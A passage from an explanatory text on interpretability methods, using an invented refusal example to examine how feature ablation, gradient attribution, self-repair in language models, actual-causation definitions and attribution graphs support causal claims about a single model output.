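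Even then, there are two ways to set a feature to zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the feature's value times its direction from the activity. The other way is to remove all activity along that direction. Suppose the feature has a value of 2, and another feature with a value of 5 points slightly the same way, adding 0.5 along the first one's direction. The first method removes the 2 and leaves the 0.5, while the second removes both and so also removes part of the second feature.

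Replacing a feature with its mean removes less than replacing it with zero. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, a component's value is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average. Zero removes both parts, while the mean removes only the deviation. If $F_1$ averages 0.1 over ordinary text, replacing its value of 2 on the painkiller question with the mean removes 1.9, and replacing it with zero removes the full 2.

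The average depends on the population, as the table shows for the painkiller question.

| Replacement for $F_1$ | Value | Margin $m$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.1 | −1.35 | 0.21 |
| Average over medical prompts | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Average over dose questions | 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

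Compared with ordinary text, the feature turned a likely answer into a likely refusal, but compared with medical prompts, it only made a likely refusal more likely. Compared with other dose questions, it had no effect, because its value here was typical of them. A moderate change in the population wouldn't matter much, though. In a mix of ordinary and medical prompts, the average would exceed 1 only if more than about 82% were medical.

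An average can also be a value that the feature never has. Suppose $F_1$ is 2 on 60% of medical prompts and zero on the rest, which gives the average of 1.2. Resampling would set it to 2 or zero, so a refusal would remain likely in 60% of runs and become unlikely in the rest. The average probability of refusal across these runs is 0.56, almost the same as when $F_1$ is set to its mean, but no single resampled run has a probability near 0.56.

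The engineer could use a question about how many painkiller tablets come in a packet as the matched prompt. If $F_1$ is 0.4 on that question, copying this value into the original run gives a margin of −0.9 and a refusal probability of 0.29. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls this noising and distinguishes it from denoising, which copies the original value into the matched run. The two can give different results. In the second invented network, where the features interact, noising lowers the margin by 2.4. If the user asking about packets seemed slightly younger ($F_2=2$), denoising would raise that prompt's margin by only 0.8.

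Li and Janson proposed optimised replacement because an ablation can insert false information, which they call spoofing, as well as delete information about the prompt. They replace the feature with the constant that does the least damage on average over a task. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can do no better, since its damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the chosen one.

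The test of optimised replacement used GPT-2-small, an early language model, and sentences in which the model had to work out who received an object. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimised replacement did only 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 33% as much as replacement with the mean, and 18% as much as resampling. In this test, most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from the inserted value, not from the loss of information.

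Optimised replacement makes no sense for one prompt considered alone. If $D$ contained only the painkiller question, the best constant would be 2, the feature's actual value, so the ablation would change nothing.

### What an average adds to a claim about one prompt

Someone who thinks that explanations need laws could argue that the engineer's single comparison was not about a single case, because an average depends on every prompt used to calculate it. For example, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) replaces the activity along a direction with its mean over 100 Wikipedia passages, so the result depends partly on what those passages contain.

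However, the engineer's wording determines whether the claim relies on other prompts. "If $F_1$ had been 0.1 instead of 2, the probability of refusal would have been 0.21" is about one prompt, and would be true even if 0.1 weren't the average of anything. The engineer needs evidence from other prompts to call 0.1 the feature's normal level, or to give that as the reason for choosing it. Calling zero the feature's default takes the same kind of evidence, since zero is the default only because the feature is inactive on most text.

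Either way, the engineer relies on a regularity in how one feature behaves across inputs. An average isn't a general law, because it doesn't determine the feature's value on every input, and this one describes only one network. The claim would be unaffected if another model's drug-dose feature averaged 3.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Dupre la Tour and Mossing derive their attribution score from mean replacement. Let $a$ be the activity on one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activity over a large set of prompts, and $d$ the feature's direction, with length 1. Mean replacement moves the activity along $d$ until it points that way only as much as the average does:

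$$a'=a-\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)\,d .$$

Let $L$ be the model's loss on the completion, which is minus the logarithm of the completion's probability. Its gradient $g$ records how fast $L$ changes as each part of the activity changes. For a small enough step, the change in loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the step:

$$L(a')-L(a)\;\approx\; g\cdot(a'-a)\;=\;-(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

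The right-hand side is the attribution score, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the prompt's tokens. One backward pass through the network gives $g$, and computing each feature's score then takes only a little arithmetic.

Like the earlier estimate of the drop in probability, this one is poor when the gradient changes substantially between the actual value and the replacement, so a long step is riskier than a short one. Replacing $F_1$ with its ordinary average raises the loss on a refusal by 1.38. At the original value, the loss falls by only 0.27 per unit increase in $F_1$, so the estimate for this step of 1.9 is 0.52. The step to the medical average is shorter, and the estimate of 0.22 is closer to the true rise of 0.35. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which Zhang and colleagues describe as adding up gradients along the path between the two values. With only three points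 on the path to the ordinary average, this method gives an estimate of 1.38.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, checked such estimates against actual zero ablations in four models. The estimates had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. Their correlation with the true effects was above 0.94 in two of the models but below 0.6 in the other two. When the researchers instead raised features to five times their highest observed values, most estimates were off by more than half. These tests used short tasks with known answers, and effects on a long refusal may be harder to estimate. An engineer explaining one response can't rely on errors averaging out and should run the actual ablation for the few highest-scoring features.

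A large gradient doesn't show that a feature contributed to the output. Suppose the invented model had a third feature that responds to mentions of an overdose and adds 4 to the margin per unit. It has the largest gradient of the three, so activating it would be the most effective way to produce a refusal. But it is zero on the painkiller question, so it contributed nothing to this refusal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients for finding features to steer a model with, and attribution for finding what caused a completion. They also suggest computing attribution on text the model itself sampled, since the aim is to explain why it produced that text.

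With mean replacement, an inactive feature can still get a score. If the overdose feature averages 0.05 over ordinary text, ablation raises it from zero to 0.05 and makes a refusal slightly more probable. Its score is therefore slightly negative, meaning that the absence of any mention of an overdose counted a little against refusing. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about how this prompt differs from others, and with zero replacement the feature's score would be zero.

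Activity alone is no better a guide to the effect of ablating a feature than the gradient alone. When Guo and colleagues had a model complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature whose activity was most strongly associated with the output hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it shows only that the feature most strongly associated with an output may not be the one whose ablation changes it most.

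### States the network never enters by itself

Even when each feature has an ordinary value, the combination can be one that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among shapes without dents or holes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes avoids the problem, because every combination of values then occurs naturally.

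They also measured the problem in language models for three procedures: adding the average difference between two conditions to the activity, replacing the activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the learned interchange interventions of Wu, Geiger and colleagues. In each case, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. None of these procedures ablates a single feature, so how large the problem is in the engineer's experiment remains unknown.

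Unnatural states are often harmless. Later layers may not use the part of the activity that has become unusual, or may depend only on whether a value is positive. Unnatural states are a problem when the edit activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

A third invented network shows what this could do to the engineer's report. Let $G$ measure how medical the prompt is, and let the refusal margin be

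$$m=G-0.5-2\max(0,\;G-F_1-0.5).$$

Suppose that on every prompt people enter, $F_1$ is at most 0.5 below $G$. The last term is then always zero, so the margin depends only on $G$. On the painkiller question both features are 2, so the margin is 1.5. Setting $F_1$ to zero makes the last term −3 and the margin −1.5. These results are the same as in the original example, but here natural variation in the drug-dose feature never affects a refusal. If the engineer had instead set $F_1$ to 1.5, a value that occurs when $G$ is 2, the margin would not have changed.

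It is still true that this network would have answered with $F_1$ at zero, and the engineer can use this to correctly predict what would happen if the company suppressed the feature. But it doesn't show that the model normally decides whether to refuse by registering that a question is about doses, because the change came entirely from a pathway that no prompt activates. The engineer can't learn that from a single ablated run, since knowing which states occur naturally requires information about the network's behaviour on many other prompts.

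Grant and colleagues suggest looking for units that become active only after the edit, or moving the edited state back towards nearby natural states and seeing whether the effect remains. An edit can also seem harmless on one prompt but change the output on another, and they acknowledge that nobody could test every context.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which part of the activity to exchange. During training, they add a penalty for edited states that stray from the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial network, the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned edits worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues say that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't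 rule them out. An engineer who ablates a ready-made feature isn't training anything, so the nearest equivalent is probably to take the replacement from a closely matched prompt.

Another possibility is that any edit of the same size would have done as much damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers by replacing the output of whole blocks with its mean. They then repeated each edit with its numbers shuffled, which kept its size but removed its connection to what the block computed. In one model, ablating the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled edit lowered it by 1.29. In another model, some real ablations did far more damage than their shuffled versions, so the test can detect blocks whose content matters.

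An engineer could similarly make several random edits of the same size on the painkiller question. If the margin fell just as much, the original result would be weak evidence about the role of drug doses. This control wouldn't expose the hidden pathway in the third network, though, since a random edit would be unlikely to activate it.

### Why a refusal rather than an answer

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. The engineer can state a contrast for the output, the feature, or both.

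Dupre la Tour and Mossing do this for the output. They sample two completions from the same prompt, one with the behaviour they want to explain and one without it, and subtract the second completion's attribution score from the first's. Whatever the two completions have in common should largely cancel. In the invented model, with the ordinary average as the replacement, the drug-dose feature scores 0.52 for refusing and −2.33 for answering. The difference is 2.85, exactly how much the ablation lowers the margin. The contrast removes the error because, with two options, the difference between their log probabilities is the margin, and the margin changes at a constant rate with $F_1$.

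Mueller describes a similar practice for single tokens. To study how a model chooses "is" after "The manager", researchers measure the logit of "is" relative to that of "are", and take the replacement from the same text with "The managers". For a whole response, the choice of contrast is less clear, because there are many possible answers and each may give a different score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over many prompts and pairs of completions, but the result describes a type of behaviour rather than explaining one particular refusal.

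A contrast in the output doesn't determine the replacement value. "Why did the model refuse rather than answer?" is the same question whether the engineer uses the ordinary average or the medical one, but the results differ. The engineer also needs to state what the feature's value is being compared with. Having a value of 2 rather than 0.1 made refusal more likely than answering, but having a value of 2 rather than 1.2 did not. Stated this way, the two results don't conflict, and neither is the real effect of the feature.

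The user's question may show which comparison is relevant. Someone who asks why the model refused when it answers almost everything else is comparing the prompt with ordinary text. If they ask why it refused this when it answers other medical questions, they need the medical average, and the drug-dose feature is then only part of the explanation. But many users won't have a comparison in mind, and even "ordinary text" could mean encyclopedia articles or conversations with the model. Stating the comparison lets others dispute the engineer's choice, but the choice is still partly arbitrary. It also doesn't guarantee that the network could ever have been in the state used for comparison.

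## When removing a cause leaves the output unchanged

Suppose the engineer ablates the drug-dose feature and the refusal margin stays at 1.5. The feature may still have helped cause the refusal. In the standard philosophical example of this, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. If both stones hit the bottle at once and either alone would have shattered it, the shattering is a case of overdetermination. If Suzy's stone shatters the bottle first, but Billy's would have done so otherwise, it is a case of preemption, and Billy's throw is a backup.

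In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. This verdict seems wrong for preemption, where only her stone touched the bottle. Anscombe relied on this kind of case when she denied that an effect has to depend on the cause it came from.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In his example, either of two neurons can alone raise a third almost to its maximum activation. When both are active, removing one hardly lowers the third's activation, so an investigator who removes each in turn might conclude that neither matters. Mueller expects such cases because neural networks are highly redundant. For instance, developers can often remove many of a network's connections without much loss of performance.

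He also cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each ablation makes some measurable difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Hang Chen and colleagues showing that standard methods can omit redundant paths, any one of which is enough for the output. This makes the worry more concrete but doesn't establish how common such paths are.

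The caveat also helps less if the engineer wants to explain which response was more likely rather than the size of the margin. Suppose two features each add 2 to a margin of 2.5. Removing either leaves 0.5, so a refusal is still more likely, but removing both gives −1.5. The refusal is overdetermined even though each feature clearly affects the margin. Engineers who record only whether the more likely response changed will therefore find more redundancy than those who record the margin.

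Lewis dealt with backups by counting something as a cause if a chain of dependences connects it to the effect, even if the effect doesn't depend on it directly. But dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

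Likewise, if one feature affects a second, and the second affects the output, ablating the first may still leave the output unchanged. The output is guaranteed to change if all of the first feature's influence passes through the second and the first can give the second any of its possible values. Mueller thinks individual features rarely meet both conditions.

Discarding every feature that doesn't affect the output is also a poor solution, because it can hide where the important ones come from. Researchers had found a feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helps it continue numbered lists, but their diagram showed nothing leading to that feature. Mueller repeated their analysis to explain the feature's activity instead of the model's output. This revealed earlier features that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. To learn why the drug-dose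 feature was active, an engineer would similarly have to make its activity the outcome to be explained.

### How language models compensate for an ablation

Backups have been a known problem in language models since *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Some attention heads, called name movers, bring the right name ("Mary") to the output. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that don't normally do this took over.

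In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original preferred token. A later attention layer often contributed more to that logit than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

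This model learned to compensate even though its developers trained it without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout was the reason models learn to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was so strong that the model did better without the head. So an engineer who knows the average self-repair for a feature can't infer how much occurred on the painkiller question.

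Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation rather than from a backup. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before the network computes its logits. Removing a component that agrees with the others makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

The rest may not involve one either, according to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four models with seven to nine billion weights judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their original values to the values they had on an otherwise identical statement with the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the original signal became weak enough, but most of the later units they examined changed in proportion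 to the signal:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the right verdict, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the original run to −1 when fully reversed. The other two terms are constants for that unit. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights, because they oppose the signal even in the unedited model. Ablating the signal removes this opposition, which looks as if another part of the model has taken over the signal's role.

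Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and the evidence for this one comes mostly from one task with one-word answers. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the units because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. However, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the same law, all as counterweights.

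Opposition between components is common in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer add something in the same direction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't be the cause of GPT-2's backup behaviour. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more overall, and heads that suppress copying had less and less effect.

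Gong and colleagues measured how much backup heads can mask the effect of removing other heads. In GPT-2 small, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their values from the original run, the margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7.

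### A definition that allows for backups

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acted or the ones that would have compensated. They suggested that theories of actual causation might help. Such theories aim to identify what caused the outcome in the case at hand, even if something else would have caused it otherwise. The best-known comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, set out Halpern's revised version of 2015. Applied to a network $f$ with input $x$, the definition counts a set of features $S$, with values $s$, as an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

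- AC1: In the original run, $S$ has the values $s$ and the outcome occurs.
- AC2: For some different values $s'$, and some set $W$ of other features with original values $w$, the outcome doesn't occur in $f_{S\leftarrow s',\,W\leftarrow w}(x)$.
- AC3: No smaller set within $S$ meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that the investigator may also hold a set $W$ of other features at their actual values. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 keeps irrelevant features out of the cause.

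In the preemption case, Billy's stone didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw isn't, because holding fixed things that actually happened can't make the bottle's breaking depend on it.

### The drug-dose feature with a backup

Consider another invented network, in which questions about medicines can activate a backup feature:

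$$F_3=2\max(0,\,1-F_1),\qquad m=1.5\,F_1+0.5\,F_2+1.5\,F_3-2.$$

On the painkiller question, $F_1$ is 2 and $F_2$ is 1, so the backup is inactive and the margin is 1.5, as before.

| Run | $F_1$ | $F_3$ | Margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $F_1$ set to zero | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $F_1$ set to zero, $F_3$ held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The ordinary ablation has no effect because the backup compensates exactly for the loss. Holding $F_3$ at zero satisfies AC2, and a cause consisting of one feature is already minimal, so the high value of $F_1$ is an actual cause of the refusal. Mueller's claim that single ablations would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, as it usually has in experiments.

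The freezing experiment in GPT-2 small uses the same method, but its result was less clear. Removing the name movers lowered the margin much more when the backups were held fixed, though the right name was still more likely on average. So the name movers pass the test if the outcome is the size of the margin, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the model to prefer the right name.

The gradient estimate for the invented network is −1.5, which is wrong about the ablation but matches the run with the backup held fixed. When $F_1$ is 2, a small change in it leaves $F_3$ at zero, so the margin changes by 1.5 per unit. The estimate extends that rate over the whole step from 2 to 0, giving a predicted fall of 3 in the margin, which would be right only if the backup stayed inactive. Integrated gradients would also include the part of the path below 1, where the backup is active and lowering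 $F_1$ raises the margin. The method would correctly predict that the ablation changes nothing, but it would therefore fail to identify $F_1$ as a cause.

The simple gradient is still not a reliable test for preemption. Suppose another question from the same user gives $F_1$ a value of 0.8. The backup is then partly active, at 0.4, and the margin is 0.3. The gradient estimate at these values correctly predicts that removing $F_1$ would raise the margin to 1.5, which suggests that the feature was working against a refusal. But removing $F_1$ with $F_3$ held at 0.4 lowers the margin to −0.9, so the feature is an actual cause of this refusal too, and the gradient has the wrong sign.

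The same network also has a version of the hiker's case. Suppose the user asks how to store the tablets, so that $F_1$ is 0, $F_3$ is 2 and the margin is again 1.5. The refusal depends on $F_3$, which is active because $F_1$ is low. But no value of $F_1$ makes an answer more likely than a refusal, whether or not the engineer holds $F_3$ fixed. The low value of $F_1$ is therefore not an actual cause of the refusal, just as the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive.

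### Two features that are each enough

For overdetermination, suppose that one feature responds to the name of a drug and another to a request for a quantity, and that the margin is

$$m=3\min(1,\,G_1+G_2)-1.5.$$

On the painkiller question both features are 1.

| Run | $G_1$ | $G_2$ | Margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $G_1$ set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $G_2$ set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
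| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Holding a feature fixed doesn't help here, because if the engineer ablates $G_1$ and holds $G_2$ at its actual value, $G_2$ keeps the margin at 1.5. The pair satisfies AC2 and neither feature alone does, so the pair also satisfies AC3. The definition therefore counts the pair as the cause and each feature as only part of it. The engineer can truthfully say that the two features together caused the refusal, though it may seem odd to deny that either stone caused the bottle to break when both hit it at once.

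This verdict depends on restricting the replacement values. If the engineer could set $G_1$ to −1, the margin would fall to −1.5 and $G_1$ would be a cause by itself. Features from the kind of sparse autoencoder described earlier can't be negative, which is a good reason to exclude −1.

Gradients miss both features because $G_1+G_2$ is well past the point where the margin stops rising. Mueller recommends activating features where they are inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. When neither feature is active, raising either to 1 takes the margin from −1.5 to 1.5, so this test would reveal both. But to run it on the painkiller question, the engineer would first have to ablate both features, and so would already have to suspect them. Running it on a different prompt would show what the features can do, but not that they had that effect on the painkiller question.

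### Searching sets of features

With 300 features active on a token, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. An engineer could ablate all the pairs, but that wouldn't be enough to find every actual cause. A preempted backup is often inactive in the original run, as $F_3$ was, so the features to hold fixed may be among the millions that were not active.

Each feature can belong to the proposed cause, be held at its actual value, or be left to respond. With $n$ features, there are up to $3^n$ combinations, or about 23 trillion for 28 features. Holding every other feature fixed would take only one run and is close to what McGrath and colleagues call the direct effect. But it would also stop any later feature from responding, including those through which the drug-dose feature normally produces a refusal.

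Strobel and colleagues search more efficiently by considering many combinations at once. For each proposed cause, their program takes a group of choices about what to hold fixed and calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every choice in the group. If the outcome occurs throughout that range, the program discards the group. If it never occurs, the program has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and continues. They prove that this finds all the minimal causes and no false ones, given a correct causal model of how the inputs affect one another.

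The tests used small networks with yes-or-no inputs. With a limit of three minutes per case, the method solved every case with up to 28 variables, whereas checking every combination did so only up to 20. At 34 variables, the method always ran out of time. These variables were inputs, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, so the results don't show that the method would work on a language model's internal features.

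Even a complete search may not give the user a simple answer. In the main test, 68.7% of the completed cases had more than one minimal cause. In another test, a network flagged households receiving food assistance for review, and the median number of causes per decision was 23. When the researchers ignored the dependencies between inputs, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious. Someone whose household was flagged presumably wants a shorter list, but the definition doesn't rank the causes.

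Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give each candidate cause a score. They imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, and if she had had better credit, it would still have rejected her for being a woman. So neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But the bank never found that her credit was bad. Holding that fixed, she would have received the loan if she had been a man, so her sex is an actual cause of the rejection and her credit isn't.

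To apply Halpern's definition, an analyst looks for any set of facts that reveals such a dependence when held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues instead draw many sets at random and average the results. Their scores matched the actual-causation verdicts in all ten checks on an invented model, and sampling remained practical when exact calculation was too slow. But the analyst has to choose how likely each set is to be drawn, and sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare set reveals. If half the draws held $F_3$ fixed, setting $F_1$ to zero would change the likelier response in half the draws, but that share would reflect the analyst's choice as much as the network.

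Gong and colleagues avoid a general search by starting from components that an investigator already suspects. Their program measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the suspected heads present and then with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. They prove that this can reveal backups that look exactly like irrelevant components in the original run. In GPT-2 small, the ranking places a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. On a wider range of tasks, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. When explaining a single response, the engineer would do better to treat such a ranking as a list of features to test.

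### What may the engineer hold fixed?

If $F_3$ isn't on the engineer's list of variables, the engineer can't hold it fixed, and $F_1$ no longer counts as a cause of the refusal. Likewise, if the list for the bottle contains only the two throws and the shattering, it leaves out which stone hit, and preemption can't be distinguished from overdetermination. Strobel and colleagues assume that someone supplies the right causal model. A network's weights provide an exact one, but someone still has to choose which features to describe it with.

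The engineer can discover $F_3$ without looking at any other prompt. They can ablate $F_1$, see which features change, and repeat the ablation while holding different groups of those features at their original values. They don't have to know which ones are backups, because AC2 requires only that ablating $F_1$ changes the output while some group is held fixed. So far this is consistent with the singularist's view, since every run uses the same network and the same prompt.

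The difficulty is that AC2 can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose that another network has no backup but has a counterweight $C$, which always equals $F_1$:

$$m=1.5\,F_1-1.5\,C+0.5\,F_2+1.$$

On the painkiller question, the margin is 1.5. Setting $F_1$ to zero also sets $C$ to zero, and the margin stays at 1.5. If the engineer sets $F_1$ to zero but holds $C$ at its actual value of 2, the margin falls to −1.5. These are the same three results as in the network with a backup, so the definition again counts $F_1$ as an actual cause. But here the counterweight cancels, on every prompt, everything the drug-dose feature adds. The network would be just as likely to refuse this user a recipe, so it would be misleading to say it refused because the question was about a dose.

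Trying intermediate values of $F_1$, and letting the other features respond, reveals the difference.

| $F_1$ | Margin with the backup | Margin with the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ahmad and colleagues object to ordinary ablation for a similar reason. Testing a single replacement value can't show whether a unit switches on or responds in proportion. In the network with a backup, the milder edit of setting the feature to 1.2 reduces the margin far more than removing the feature completely, so an engineer who tried several values would realise that something was compensating.

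The table alone doesn't justify treating the two networks differently, because AC2 allows the engineer to hold either $F_3$ or $C$ fixed. The engineer could hold only features that were inactive in the original run. This rule would permit holding $F_3$ at zero but not $C$ at 2, which gives the sensible verdict in both networks. But it assumes that inactivity is a feature's normal state, and the engineer can learn that only from other prompts. Holding $F_3$ at zero also creates a combination that no question about medicines would produce, so the result could come from a hidden pathway.

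The engineer therefore needs general knowledge about this network, namely how $F_3$ or $C$ responds as $F_1$ changes, and perhaps what values these features normally have. The first is a regularity of the limited kind that Woodward requires, and neither depends on other models.

The choice of variables is harder to justify in this way. If a different sparse autoencoder had combined $F_1$ and $F_3$ into a single feature for questions about medicines, ablating that feature would have removed both and lowered the margin to −1.5. The engineer would have found an ordinary but-for cause with no sign of a backup.

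## Whether the features and their labels belong to the model

In the network with a backup, the engineer could discover the backup only because the sparse autoencoder had given it a separate feature. The wording of the engineer's report also depends on more than the model, because somebody has to name each feature.

Suppose a second user asks whether they can take a cold remedy before a school trip. On this message, the drug-dose feature of the original invented model is 1 and the youth feature is 2, so the model is more likely to refuse than to answer, unless the engineer sets the youth feature to zero. The engineer could report either of these:

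- Removing the activity along this direction made an answer more likely than a refusal.
- The model refused because it took the user for a child.

The two runs establish the claim about the direction, but the claim about the child also depends on the label "youth", which summarises when the feature is active across many inputs. To write a label, researchers usually read the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. If most of those passages were messages from schoolchildren, the feature might respond to young users, to any mention of a child, or to anything about school, so this user could be a teacher. The ablation can't show which label is right, because it would give the same numbers in every case.

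Researchers can also have another language model write the labels, then score each label by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score shows only that the label correlates with the feature's activity. It doesn't show what the feature does to the output.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

An ablation shows that a feature mattered, but not how its activity reached the output. An attribution graph diagrams how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for drawing such graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

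They start by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. This substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a block will output instead of rewriting activity that is already there. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. Write $a^{k}$ for the values of the features at layer $k$, and $W^{k\to\ell}$ for the weights with which they write to layer $\ell$. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is then

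$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The substitute isn't a very good copy of the model when it runs by itself. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and freeze them, which fixes how much information each position takes from the others. They do the same with the factors that normalisation uses to rescale the residual stream. They then add an error term wherever the features failed to reproduce a block's output. The adjusted substitute gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt, though it may not arrive at them in the same way.

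Freezing these parts makes the influence of one feature on another linear. If feature $s$ has the value $a_s$, and the weight of its connection to feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, it contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to the input of $t$. A feature with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.4, for example, contributes 0.8. The contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms add up to the total input of $t$, which becomes active if that total exceeds a threshold.

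A short prompt can still produce millions of links, so the next step is to prune the graph. To measure how much each feature matters, Ameisen and colleagues add up its influence on the output over every route. They put the sizes of the links in a matrix $A$, scaled so that the links into each feature sum to 1, and calculate

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

Here $A$ covers direct links, $A^2$ covers two-step routes, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten features. Then they label the remaining features by hand and group those that play the same role. In one prompt, the model had to form an acronym from a name containing the word "Digital". Three features responded to that word in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped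 them.

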